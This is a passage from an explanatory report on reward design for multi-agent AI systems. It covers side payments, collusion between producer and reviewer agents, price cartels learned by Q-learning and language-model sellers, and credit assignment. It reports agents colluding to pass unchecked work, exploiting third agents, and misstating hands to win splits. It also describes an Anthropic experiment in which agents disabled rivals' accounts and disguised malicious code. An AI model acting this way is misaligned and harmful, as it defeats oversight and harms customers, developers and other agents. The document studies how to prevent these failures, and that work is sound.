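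The same sum covers partial sharing. If the producer earns *s* per accepted item and the reviewer gives the producer's reward a weight *w* relative to its own, the reviewer checks if

*qP* ≥ 7.5 + *ws*

With *s* = 10, mixing in the producer's reward at a weight of 0.3 raises the threshold to 10.5, and equal weights raise it to 17.5. The threshold also rises when the producer has more at stake. If the producer earns 30 per accepted item and can transfer reward freely, the threshold rises to 37.5, so a penalty that works for routine items may fail for the most valuable ones.

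When agents learn to reward each other, the result isn't always good even for them as a group. Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could give rewards with one that couldn't in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent that couldn't give rewards learned to cooperate, while the other defected. Their total reward was about −3, compared with −2 if both had cooperated. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using rewards to exploit others.

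A developer could try to steer the sharing towards its own goal. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues did this in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* by replacing the agents' total loss in D3C with a goal chosen by the designer, such as lower emissions from traffic. This worked for some goals. In one test, two agents each chose a number from 0 to 1, where 0 was outright defection. Shares that add up to 1 could lead them to many outcomes with both numbers below a half or both above it, but not to outcomes with one on each side. Letting agents discard part of their losses removed this limit.

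Kwon and colleagues point out that mixing rewards has no effect if all the agents have the same objective, because a weighted average of identical rewards is the same reward. If the producer and reviewer are both rewarded only for acceptances, no mixture of their rewards will penalise a bad item. The developer has to put that penalty into at least one agent's reward first.

### When side deals help an employer

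In economics, a side contract is a private deal between two people who work for the same employer. Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion in organisations has an employer, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor may find evidence that the employer could use, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the employer has to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as silence is worth to the worker. The threshold of 17.5 follows the same logic. Of that, 7.5 makes up for the reviewer's effort, and the other 10 matches what the producer earns when a bad item gets through. Fees for finding faults are another way to outbid the producer.

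Side contracts can also help the employer. In *Regulating trade among agents*, Holmström and Milgrom (1990) asked which trades an employer should allow. In economic models of this kind, the answer depends largely on what the agents know about each other. If they can see each other's effort and the employer can't, they can reward and discipline each other in ways the employer can't. But their deals tend to undo the employer's incentives if they know no more than the employer does.

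In the review game, suppose *qP* stays at 12.5 and the reviewer pays the producer 2 per item in return for a promise to reimburse any penalties. The reviewer no longer has a reason to check, since it loses 2 instead of 3. The outcome then depends on whether the producer can tell which of its items are bad.

If it can't, the reviewer accepts everything. The producer earns 10 + 2 − 5 = 7, one more than it would without the deal, and the developer gets −2.

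If the producer can mark its bad items, leaving one unmarked earns it 10 but loses it 12.5 in expected reimbursements. It therefore marks them, and the reviewer rejects them without spending effort. Here, a mark counts as finding the item bad. The producer earns 6 + 2 = 8 and the developer gets 6, twice what it gets from ordinary checking. The same contract that harms the developer in the other case produces the best possible outcome here.

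### Coalitions against a third agent

A bargain can also come at another agent's expense. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) trained three agents on a game in which each starts with five chips. On its turn, an agent either gives one of its own chips to another player or discards it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, which is shared if there is a tie. Without contracts, the agents learned to discard all their chips and got 1/3 each.

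The researchers then let two of the agents sign binding contracts about their next moves. They exchanged chips, consistently split the prize equally, and left the third agent with nothing. Since the prize is fixed, everything they gained came from the third agent. When all three could sign contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair. Alliances also formed when the environment fined agents for breaking a promise instead of forcing them to keep it.

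Hughes and colleagues intended this result, since they wanted to teach agents to form alliances. But the agents had no way to distinguish the alliances the researchers wanted from cartels. Sellers that could pay one another might keep prices high in much the same way.

Later that year, an OpenAI study found a coalition among agents that had shared rewards only during training. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) randomly divided agents into groups for each training episode and gave them random shares of their teammates' rewards. The agents received only noisy information about who shared with whom, so they had to judge from behaviour who was on their side. Baker then tested them without any reward sharing.

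The Oasis test environment had three agents but only enough food for two. Agents earned a reward of 1 for each step they survived, lost a lot if they died, and could attack one another. Among agents trained on purely selfish rewards, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Agents trained with random reward sharing died less often and earned more on average, but up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode fell on one agent. The other two had learned to team up and mostly keep it away from the food.

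The experiment used small networks trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence about how likely a modern language model is to do the same. The agents also didn't choose to share their rewards or negotiate terms. The third agent suffered a larger share of the deaths, but there were fewer deaths overall, so we can't tell how much worse off it was than under selfish training. The experiment is still a useful precedent because the agents kept forming coalitions after their rewards were no longer shared. Baker saw this as progress on cooperation, but it was progress for only two of the three agents.

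### Restricting payments or making them visible

Defenders of traded rewards can reply that the developer controls the trading system and could cap transfers, allow only certain kinds, or record them all.

A cap on payments can work in the review game. When *qP* is 12.5, the reviewer needs at least 2 to accept an item blindly, whereas notes can sell for 1.5. A cap between these amounts blocks the bribe and allows the useful trade. But if fewer audits lower *qP* to 10, the reviewer needs only 1, which is also the least the producer would accept for writing notes, so no cap can block the bribe and still allow the trade. The developer would have to know these values to set the cap, and agents could get around a limit on each payment by splitting a bribe into several. Yang and colleagues capped gifts at 2 or 3 points, deliberately high enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. A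 cap chosen that way may also allow bribes for bad acceptances.

Allowing only certain kinds of payment is more promising. Christoffersen and colleagues wrote a narrow type of contract for each game. In Cleanup, for example, agents could pay only for waste that another agent had cleared. The developer of the review game could let reviewers pay for notes and ban all payments from producers to reviewers. This would stop the direct bribe, but it would also rule out the best deal for the developer, in which a producer that knows which of its items are bad promises to reimburse penalties. Someone also has to work out in advance which trades are useful, and Christoffersen and colleagues consider this need to design contracts by hand an obstacle to using them in more realistic settings.

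Making payments visible helps if the developer acts on them. It could audit every item for which the producer has paid the reviewer. With a penalty of 50, *qP* would then be 50 for those items, far above 17.5, and the bribe would no longer be worth paying. Reading the contracts alone is less reliable, because the promise to reimburse penalties looks the same whether it leads to honest marking or blind acceptance. The developer would also have to check the quality of the accepted items.

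The developer could also refuse to enforce contracts, which removes the easiest route to a bargain, but agents that meet repeatedly can enforce one themselves. Suppose the reviewer accepts an item unchecked and the producer then pays it 3. If the payment doesn't arrive, the reviewer checks every later item. The producer saves 3 by not paying but gives up a gain of 1 in every later round, so paying is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 3/4. In the chip game, Hughes and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that copied its partner's moves. The partner learned to exchange chips with it and share the prize, although neither could sign a contract.

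Agents may not need payments to collude. Two agents that review each other's work can trade approvals without leaving anything in the payment record. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, some pairs of language models agreed to accept each other's work even though they had no way to transfer reward. A producer can also offer a reviewer free notes on other items. Restrictions on payments are therefore most useful if the developer also keeps reviewers from depending on the producers they review, for example by assigning reviewers at random and never letting two agents review each other.

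## Why rewarding each agent for trading profit can fail

If each agent keeps only what it earns in a market, no agent gains directly from another's success. Competition should then push prices down to cost, because a rival can undercut any seller that charges more and take its customers. Competition should also give each job to the agent that can do it most cheaply, because that agent can bid lowest, and the developer doesn't need to know anyone's costs in advance.

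This reasoning works if the agents meet once. But agents usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a seller that cuts its price today has to consider what its rival will charge tomorrow.

### When a high price can last

Suppose two sellers earn 10 each per round if both charge a high price, and 6 each if they compete. (They still earn something when they compete because their products differ slightly.) A seller that undercuts the high price earns 15 in that round, but its rival then competes in every later round. With discount factor γ, keeping the price high is worth at least as much as undercutting if

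10/(1 − γ) ≥ 15 + 6γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9γ, or γ ≥ 5/9. In general,

γ ≥ (undercutting profit − colluding profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit)

The top of the fraction is what a seller gains by undercutting once. The Prisoner's Dilemma threshold of 1/3 comes from the same formula.

The threshold is higher when rivals are slower to notice a price cut. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, the seller collects 15 three times, and γ has to be at least 0.82, so public prices that update instantly make collusion easier. Having more sellers makes collusion harder. If *n* sellers of identical products share a monopoly profit equally, a seller that undercuts the others can take nearly all of it, and the competition that follows leaves everyone with nothing. The threshold is then 1 − 1/*n*, which is 1/2 for two sellers and 3/4 for four.

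The punishment can be temporary. In the first example, two rounds of competition are enough to deter undercutting if γ is at least about 0.72.

Meeting the condition makes a high price possible, but competing in every round is also an equilibrium for any γ. Agents that can't talk to each other still have to coordinate on the high price.

### Sellers that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning algorithms would do this by themselves. They trained two simulated sellers, each on its own profit, with a method called Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each action *a* in each state *s*. After it acts, earns a profit π and reaches a new state *s*′, it updates one entry:

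Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)Q(*s*, *a*) + α[π + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

The learning rate α sets how much each new experience changes the estimate. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, and each seller chose among 15 prices, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The sellers chose prices at random at first, then less and less often as training went on. They knew nothing about demand at the start and could not communicate.

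Training stopped when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. At one middling setting, this took 850,000 rounds on average. Calvano and colleagues then measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit under one-round competition, and π_M is the profit if one owner set both prices. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9.

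To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price to the level that would earn it the most in a single round, then let both sellers carry on as they had learned. The other seller cut its price in the next round, and the two prices climbed back over roughly five to seven rounds. For example, when both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other seller's price fell to about 1.54. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

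When the forced cut was small, both sellers priced below it in the next round before returning to the high price. This looks like punishment, because prices drifting back to their usual level would not first move further away.

Δ was 85 per cent in the main setting. The table shows how Δ changed when Calvano and colleagues altered one feature of the market at a time.

| Change to the market | Δ (%) |
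|---|---|
| Three sellers | 64 |
| Four sellers | 56 |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71 |
| Moderate random changes in demand | 80 |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16 |

The last row matters most to developers because they choose the discount factor used in training. In theory, full collusion in this market requires a discount factor of at least about 0.4, and most of the extra profit disappeared below that level. Up to 12 of the remaining 16 points could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest allowed price. But a low discount factor reduces the weight an agent gives to all later profits, including those unrelated to collusion. At 0.35, a profit three rounds away counts for only 4 per cent of its value, so the agent would be bad at managing stock or keeping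 customers.

Changing the agents' partners helped only briefly. When the researchers paired trained sellers with sellers they had not trained with, Δ fell to about 20 per cent, but it rose most of the way back in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Other market rules may be safer. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, trained agents to bid for public contracts in a model where a single low bid defeats everyone who bids high. They found that this rule generally, but not always, resists tacit collusion. In their model, *n* equally strong bidders can bid either a fair price or α times that price (α here is not the learning rate above). The formula for the discount factor gives a threshold of (*n* − α)/(*n* − 1). For a 30 per cent overcharge, this is 0.7 with two bidders and 0.925 with five.

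But winner-takes-all competition isn't a reliable safeguard. Calvano and colleagues also tested identical products, so all customers went to the cheaper seller, and Δ was still above 77 per cent.

### Collusion or a failure to learn

High prices alone don't prove that algorithms have colluded. Many economists call it collusion only if sellers keep prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. On this view, sellers that charge too much because they never discovered that undercutting would raise their profits have learned badly rather than colluded.

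Calvano and colleagues discuss an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) in which Q-learning sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Even sellers that had no memory and cared only about the current round restricted output, which raises prices. They couldn't punish anyone and had no reason to fear punishment, yet they restricted output more than far-sighted sellers with memory did. Learning can also fail when two identical algorithms without any randomness try every new price at the same moment, so neither ever observes what happens when it undercuts alone.

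Bad learning doesn't explain Calvano and colleagues' main result very well. In about half of the sessions in their main setting, each seller's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average sellers gave up only 0.2 per cent of the value available to them. Sellers without memory made only modest extra profits. But the strategies were rarely optimal in situations the sellers seldom reached, so some of the punishments would not have been worth carrying out.

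The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More exploration can help sellers that never discovered undercutting. But in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, collusion tended to be strongest when the sellers explored a lot and learned slowly. A developer who mistook those high prices for a failure to learn, and added exploration to fix it, might push them higher.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, showed that prices can be high even if no seller makes threats or learns badly. One seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, meaning one that in the long run earns about as much as the best single price in hindsight. A second seller then chooses a pricing policy to suit that algorithm. This policy may ignore the first seller's prices entirely, in which case it can't contain a threat.

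Suppose, for example, that two sellers have no production costs and a buyer will pay up to 10. The second seller charges 10 or 4 with equal probability every round. If the first seller charges just under 4, it always makes the sale and earns almost 4. If it charges just under 10, it makes the sale half the time and earns almost 5 on average, so a no-regret algorithm learns to charge just under 10. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it charges 4, earning an average of 2 per round. The buyer pays about 7 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

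Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices follow if the second seller does at least as well as it would with random pricing. Their proof guarantees only a low price, but in their numerical results the price is about 74 per cent of the monopoly price or more. They also show that, if the first seller's algorithm meets a stricter no-regret standard, the second seller can use a fixed random policy that is profitable for both sellers and gives neither a reason to switch.

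However, if both sellers in the same simple market use one of several common no-regret algorithms, their prices fall to the competitive level. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that auditing both sellers for the stricter kind of regret would catch the second seller.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover cases like this. That seems right for a developer, since the absence of threats does not help the customers. The second seller's policy is profitable only because of how the first one learns, so the sellers are coordinating as well as charging a high price. Two sellers that independently failed to discover undercutting would not be coordinating, although their customers might pay just as much.

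### Language models told to maximise profit

Q-learning sellers need so many rounds of practice that few businesses could train them in a real market. Language models avoid this problem. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out, a business can use them without costly training for its particular market.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents, which they prompted but did not train, in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent set a price in 300 rounds, saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales, and wrote plans and insights that it could read in the next round. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, and the agents could not send messages.

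The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability, and the second added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but they were higher under the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. The second produced an average price of 1.69 and a Δ of about 55 per cent.

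In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit corresponded to a Δ of 43 per cent, so the problem persisted with a newer model.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war helped keep prices up. They returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both replacements also erased the agent's insights, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effects are small, so fear of price wars is probably only part of the reason prices stayed high.

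Prompting agents to discount the future did not have the same effect as a low discount factor in training. When the researchers told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans expressed concern about price wars 1.8 times as often. The prompt gave no number for the discount, so the agents may still have valued later profit enough to keep prices high.

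When an agent with the first instructions faced one with the second, the agent with the second instructions charged less and earned more. Training on profit would therefore reward undercutting within such a pair, but pairs in which both agents avoid undercutting earn more in total. These experiments didn't change any model weights, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

Language models can also hold prices down when they are the buyers. In a repeated auction, Fish and colleagues gave two agents the same value for an item and had the winner pay its own bid. Competing bidders should bid the full value and make no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, at the seller's expense, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. Each version had only 12 runs.

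Agents can also collude by not competing with each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them.

### Price-fixing and sabotage

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes pricing games it ran with three to eight agents. The agents had the same wholesale costs, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Again, this goal came from their instructions, not from training on the game. When given a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

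Without the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with identical costs should also charge identical prices when they compete, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the prices were above cost. It also doesn't report the number of runs, so the size of the effect can't be compared with Fish and colleagues' results.

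In another experiment, agents with incompatible goals did fight each other. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, the agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But a Mythos 5 agent sometimes locked the others out before negotiating.

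These agents were trying to finish a task, not earn a profit, so the experiment doesn't show how often trading agents would sabotage each other, but it does show that agents with separate goals can compete in ways that help nobody. An own-profit reward may encourage sabotage whenever harming a rival is cheaper than serving customers better, because the saboteur's reward doesn't include the rival's losses.

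The same kinds of models can work together when their goals match. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Separate agents found 21, but generated about a quarter as much text. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas the separate agents had searched. Within those areas, the two methods used similar resources per flaw, so the forum may have made little difference to efficiency.

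### Harms that no agent pays for

Even if agents neither collude nor sabotage each other, rewarding each one for its own profit doesn't account for the harm it does to others. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they sent it up to 30 requests per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each request delayed everyone else's jobs, but the agent that sent it wasn't penalized for the delay.

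In the review game, competition can drive out the only reviewer worth hiring. Suppose reviewers bid for the job and the developer hires the cheapest. A reviewer that checks items needs a fee of at least 3 to cover its effort, but one that accepts everything makes no effort and can bid almost nothing. The developer therefore hires the careless reviewer and gets −2 per item. If it had paid 3 for a reviewer that checks, it would have got 6 − 3 = 3 per item.

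The developer can fix this with the audits and penalties described earlier, again allowing a reviewer to reject only items it has found to be bad. Once the expected penalty is above 7.5 per bad item accepted, a careless reviewer has to bid more than 3, so the reviewer that checks wins the job.

Competition can also increase harm to people outside the market. In the earlier market, each unit costs 2 to make and customers buy 10 − *P* units at price *P*. Suppose a new process lowers the cost to 1 but harms bystanders by 3 for every unit sold. A seller that keeps the old process can't match its rivals' prices, so under competition all sellers switch.

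| Market | Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Customers' surplus | Harm to bystanders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, old process | 2 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Competition, new process | 1 | 9 | 0 | 40.5 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Cartel, new process | 5.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 |

With the new process, the cartel does half as much harm to bystanders as the competing sellers because it sells half as much. Its net benefit is also higher, although customers are much worse off. Breaking up the cartel would lower the price but double the harm. If someone can tell which process each seller uses, charging sellers 3 for each unit made with the new process would raise its cost from 1 to 4 and make the old process cheaper again.

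## Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

Under a shared reward, an agent that does nothing gets the same reward as the teammate that solved the problem. When the team succeeds, training reinforces the idle agent's behaviour along with that of its teammates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this free-riding among five failures that recur when developers train teams of language models.

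When every agent's reward is the whole team's score, it is hard to tell from that reward how much any one agent contributed. Suppose ten agents each add a point to the score half the time, independently of one another. Each agent's own work then accounts for a tenth of the variance in its reward, and the rest is noise from the other nine. This differs from the problem of splitting a bonus, where a worker who gets a tenth of the bonus gets only a tenth of what extra effort adds to it, and so may not bother. An agent under a shared reward gets all of what its effort adds.

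Rewarding each agent for its own contribution reduces that noise. Whether it also discourages collusion depends on how the developer scores that contribution.

### Idle agents in language-model teams

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found idle agents in a two-agent system for solving mathematics problems. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps, and a reasoning agent carries them out. Both run on the same weights with different prompts. The training reward depends only on the final answer, and every turn by either agent gets the same credit.

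The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and recording how much this changed the model's predictions for the next message. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or just summarised what the planner had written. Across seven benchmarks, the trained pair averaged 52.0 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model, while a single trained agent averaged 55.1 per cent.

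Besides the shared reward, the training formula also contributed to the idleness, because it divided the credit for each attempt by the number of turns it took. For the same reward, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn attempt and 1/4 in a four-turn attempt. Attempts with blank replies tended to be shorter, so training reinforced them more strongly. Removing the division reduced the idleness but didn't end it.

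Zhang and colleagues then gave agents extra credit for influential messages. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, with a separate reward for restarts that helped. With all three changes, the pair's average rose to 58.4 per cent. On a set of olympiad problems, the pair scored 52.3 per cent with all the changes and 45.3 per cent without the credit for influence.

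An agent can have a lot of influence without helping, though, as when a reviewer talks its teammates out of a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues combined the credit for influence with a reward for the right answer, which should limit this problem in mathematics but wouldn't help much with a grader that counts acceptances.

### Three ways to assign credit

The simplest remedy rewards each agent for its own output:

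Rᵢ = rᵢ

where rᵢ is a separate score for agent *i*'s work. This suits work that splits cleanly, such as a program with separate tests for each component. But an agent then has no reason to help a teammate, like the producer that wouldn't write notes to save the reviewer effort.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed another remedy, the difference reward, around 2000. It keeps the group's score, G, but subtracts the score the group would have had if agent *i* had taken some default action:

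Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is what agent *i* did, a₋ᵢ is what the others did, and cᵢ is the default, such as doing nothing. In the team of ten, each agent's difference reward is one if it added its point and zero if it didn't. An agent also gets credit for helping a teammate if the help raises the group's score.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a related method in 2018, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. Instead of a fixed default, it compares an agent's action with the average of what the agent might have done:

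Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′|oᵢ) Q(s, (a′, a₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over agent *i*'s possible actions a′, oᵢ is what the agent observes, and Q is a learned estimate of the group's long-run score. Subtracting the second term, the counterfactual baseline, makes the learning updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

These comparisons are hard to make in a conversation. Without a teammate's message, the other agents would have written something else, so the developer has to rerun everything that followed. Zhang and colleagues thought this would take too much computation during training, so they measured only the effect on the next message and averaged it over similar messages.

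Difference rewards also give no credit for redundant work. If two testers find the same bug, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get zero. A Shapley value avoids this by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. It gives each tester half the credit, but computing it for a team of nine agents means scoring 512 subteams, including the empty one.

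### What better credit doesn't fix

Suppose the system in the review game rejects any item that nobody reviews. The reviewer's difference reward is then its effect relative to rejection, which is worth 0 to everyone. If the system accepts unreviewed items instead, the reviewer's effect is 10 lower on the recorded score and 2 higher on the developer's value, but the ranking of its choices on each score does not change.

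| Score and default | Reviewer checks | Reviewer accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded score, default is rejection | 6 | 10 |
| Recorded score, default is acceptance | −4 | 0 |
| Developer's value, default is rejection | 3 | −2 |
| Developer's value, default is acceptance | 5 | 0 |

When the reward is based on the recorded score, accepting everything always earns the reviewer 4 more than checking. If the reviewer's effort is also deducted, checking earns 3 instead of 6 when the default is rejection, and the gap grows to 7. When the reward is based on the developer's value, checking always earns 5 more than accepting everything.

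Counterfactual baselines lead to the same result. If the reviewer currently checks half the time, the baseline for the recorded score is 8, so checking gets −2 and blind acceptance gets +2. The baseline for the developer's value is 0.5, so checking gets +2.5 and blind acceptance gets −2.5.

This happens because both methods subtract a quantity that the agent's current action can't change. An action that raises the shared reward therefore raises the difference reward by the same amount. If the shared reward favours collusion, so does the difference reward, and the agents may learn to collude faster because the signal is clearer. In a large team, a reviewer might take a long time to notice the extra 4 points from skipping checks in a noisy team score, but a difference reward makes them obvious.

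The developer can base the reward on the value it receives only if it knows which items are good, and the reviewer was meant to find that out. The developer could inspect a random sample and reward the agents only on those items, as long as the agents can't tell which items are in the sample. Better credit assignment would then help, because it would get more information from each inspection.

### Shorter horizons

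A developer can also limit how far into the future an agent's reward extends. An agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to keep a bargain that depends on future rounds, such as giving something up now in return for a favour later. The discount-factor condition for price cartels applies here too. But a short horizon doesn't prevent collusion that raises an agent's reward immediately. Under a shared recorded score, for example, blind acceptance earns 10 instead of 6 in the same round.

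In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested short horizons by training a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They trained it on its own profit against a scripted rival that undercut it. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the model from one run with a discount factor γ of 0.9 charged 1.16 when it faced a copy of itself. With γ = 0, the price was 0.05.

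The shorter horizon made little difference when the model trained against copies of itself, because prices ended near the competitive level anyway. It also didn't stop the model from holding back in a simulated financial market, where traders can raise their joint profits by placing smaller orders. The model held back slightly more than a profit-maximising cartel would, and it learned the same behaviour with γ = 0. It had learned to order the exact value shown in its prompt, and a short horizon doesn't correct that habit because it only removes the incentive to keep a collusive bargain.

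It can also make agents worse at long tasks. Suppose tidying a program costs an agent 2 points this round and saves it 1 point in each of the next five. Tidying is worthwhile only if

γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ ≥ 2

or γ is at least about 0.71. The two sellers in the earlier example could keep their price high if γ was at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Any discount factor low enough to prevent that cartel would also stop the agent from tidying the program.

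A more selective approach ends the horizon where the task ends. In the review game, an agent's reward for an item could include everything that later happens to that item but nothing that happens to other items. A producer that has promised to pay for a blind acceptance would then have no reason to pay, because the benefit of paying comes from future items. This is less useful for agents that work together for hours on one project, since they can make and carry out a bargain within the same task.

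### Separate rewards where cooperation is wanted

Giving each agent its own reward can also destroy cooperation that the developer wants. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on games in which two agents do better by cooperating. Each agent trained against copies of itself and received only its own payoff as a reward.

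One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise it. Another, Trust-and-Split, required communication. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values a coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. They earn 100 between them if they tell the truth and give all the coins to the agent that values them more, but only 55 if both ask for everything and get half each.

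Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated somewhat at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, agents reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins.

An agent trained this way could also exploit a model that wasn't learning. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against a fixed copy of GPT-5 nano, and after about 150 training steps the Qwen agent was taking a growing share of the reward. It sometimes misstated which hand won and asked for a split that favoured itself. They ran this experiment only once because of the cost.

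Agents rewarded for their combined payoff earned the maximum when they played each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them. A developer whose agents will meet unfamiliar agents may therefore want something between selfishness and unconditional help.

### Taking account of what others learn

Ordinary training treats an agent's partners as part of the environment. Learning-aware training also takes into account how the agent's behaviour changes what its partners learn. The first such method was LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) sets it out, agent 1 lowers the loss it would have after its partner's next learning step:

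L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − η∇L₂(θ₁, θ₂))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters, η is the partner's learning rate, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. The partner's learning step depends on what agent 1 does, so agent 1 learns to act in ways that teach its partner to treat it well. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating after the partner cooperates and defecting after it defects.

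LOLA has to know how its partner learns, and it needs computations that grow with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues used a simpler method, Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent would expect on average. In round *t*, the method replaces agent 1's advantage A₁,ₜ with

A₁,ₜ + βγ × (Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁,ₖ) × A₂,ₜ

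where *k* runs over earlier rounds and β sets how much the partner's advantage matters. If earlier rounds went well for agent 1, the term in brackets is positive, and training reinforces actions that help agent 2. If they went badly, it reinforces actions that hurt agent 2.

For example, let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. Agent 1 considers an action that makes it lose 1 and its partner gain 2. If agent 1 had an advantage of +2 in its only earlier round, the action counts as −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 2.24, and training makes it more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the action counts as −4.24, and training makes it less likely.

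Agents trained with this method learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated with cooperative partners and lost little to greedy ones. In a game where agents divided hats, books and balls without exchanging messages, they earned about 86 per cent of what full cooperation would bring, but a single defection could make them defect from then on. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight training runs reached high joint payoffs.

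Piche and colleagues then froze the six successful agents and trained new selfish agents against them. The new agents couldn't exploit the frozen ones and learned to cooperate instead. The experiments covered only two-player games of ten rounds, so they don't show how well the method works in larger teams or on real tasks.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, gave agents a much longer horizon, covering many episodes of a game. Between episodes, the agent's partner learned from a batch of B games played in parallel. The credit for an action in one of those games is

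(1/B) × [reward still to come in that game's current episode + reward from later episodes in all B games]

Later rewards from all the games count because an action in one game affects what the partner learns, and so how it plays in every game afterwards.

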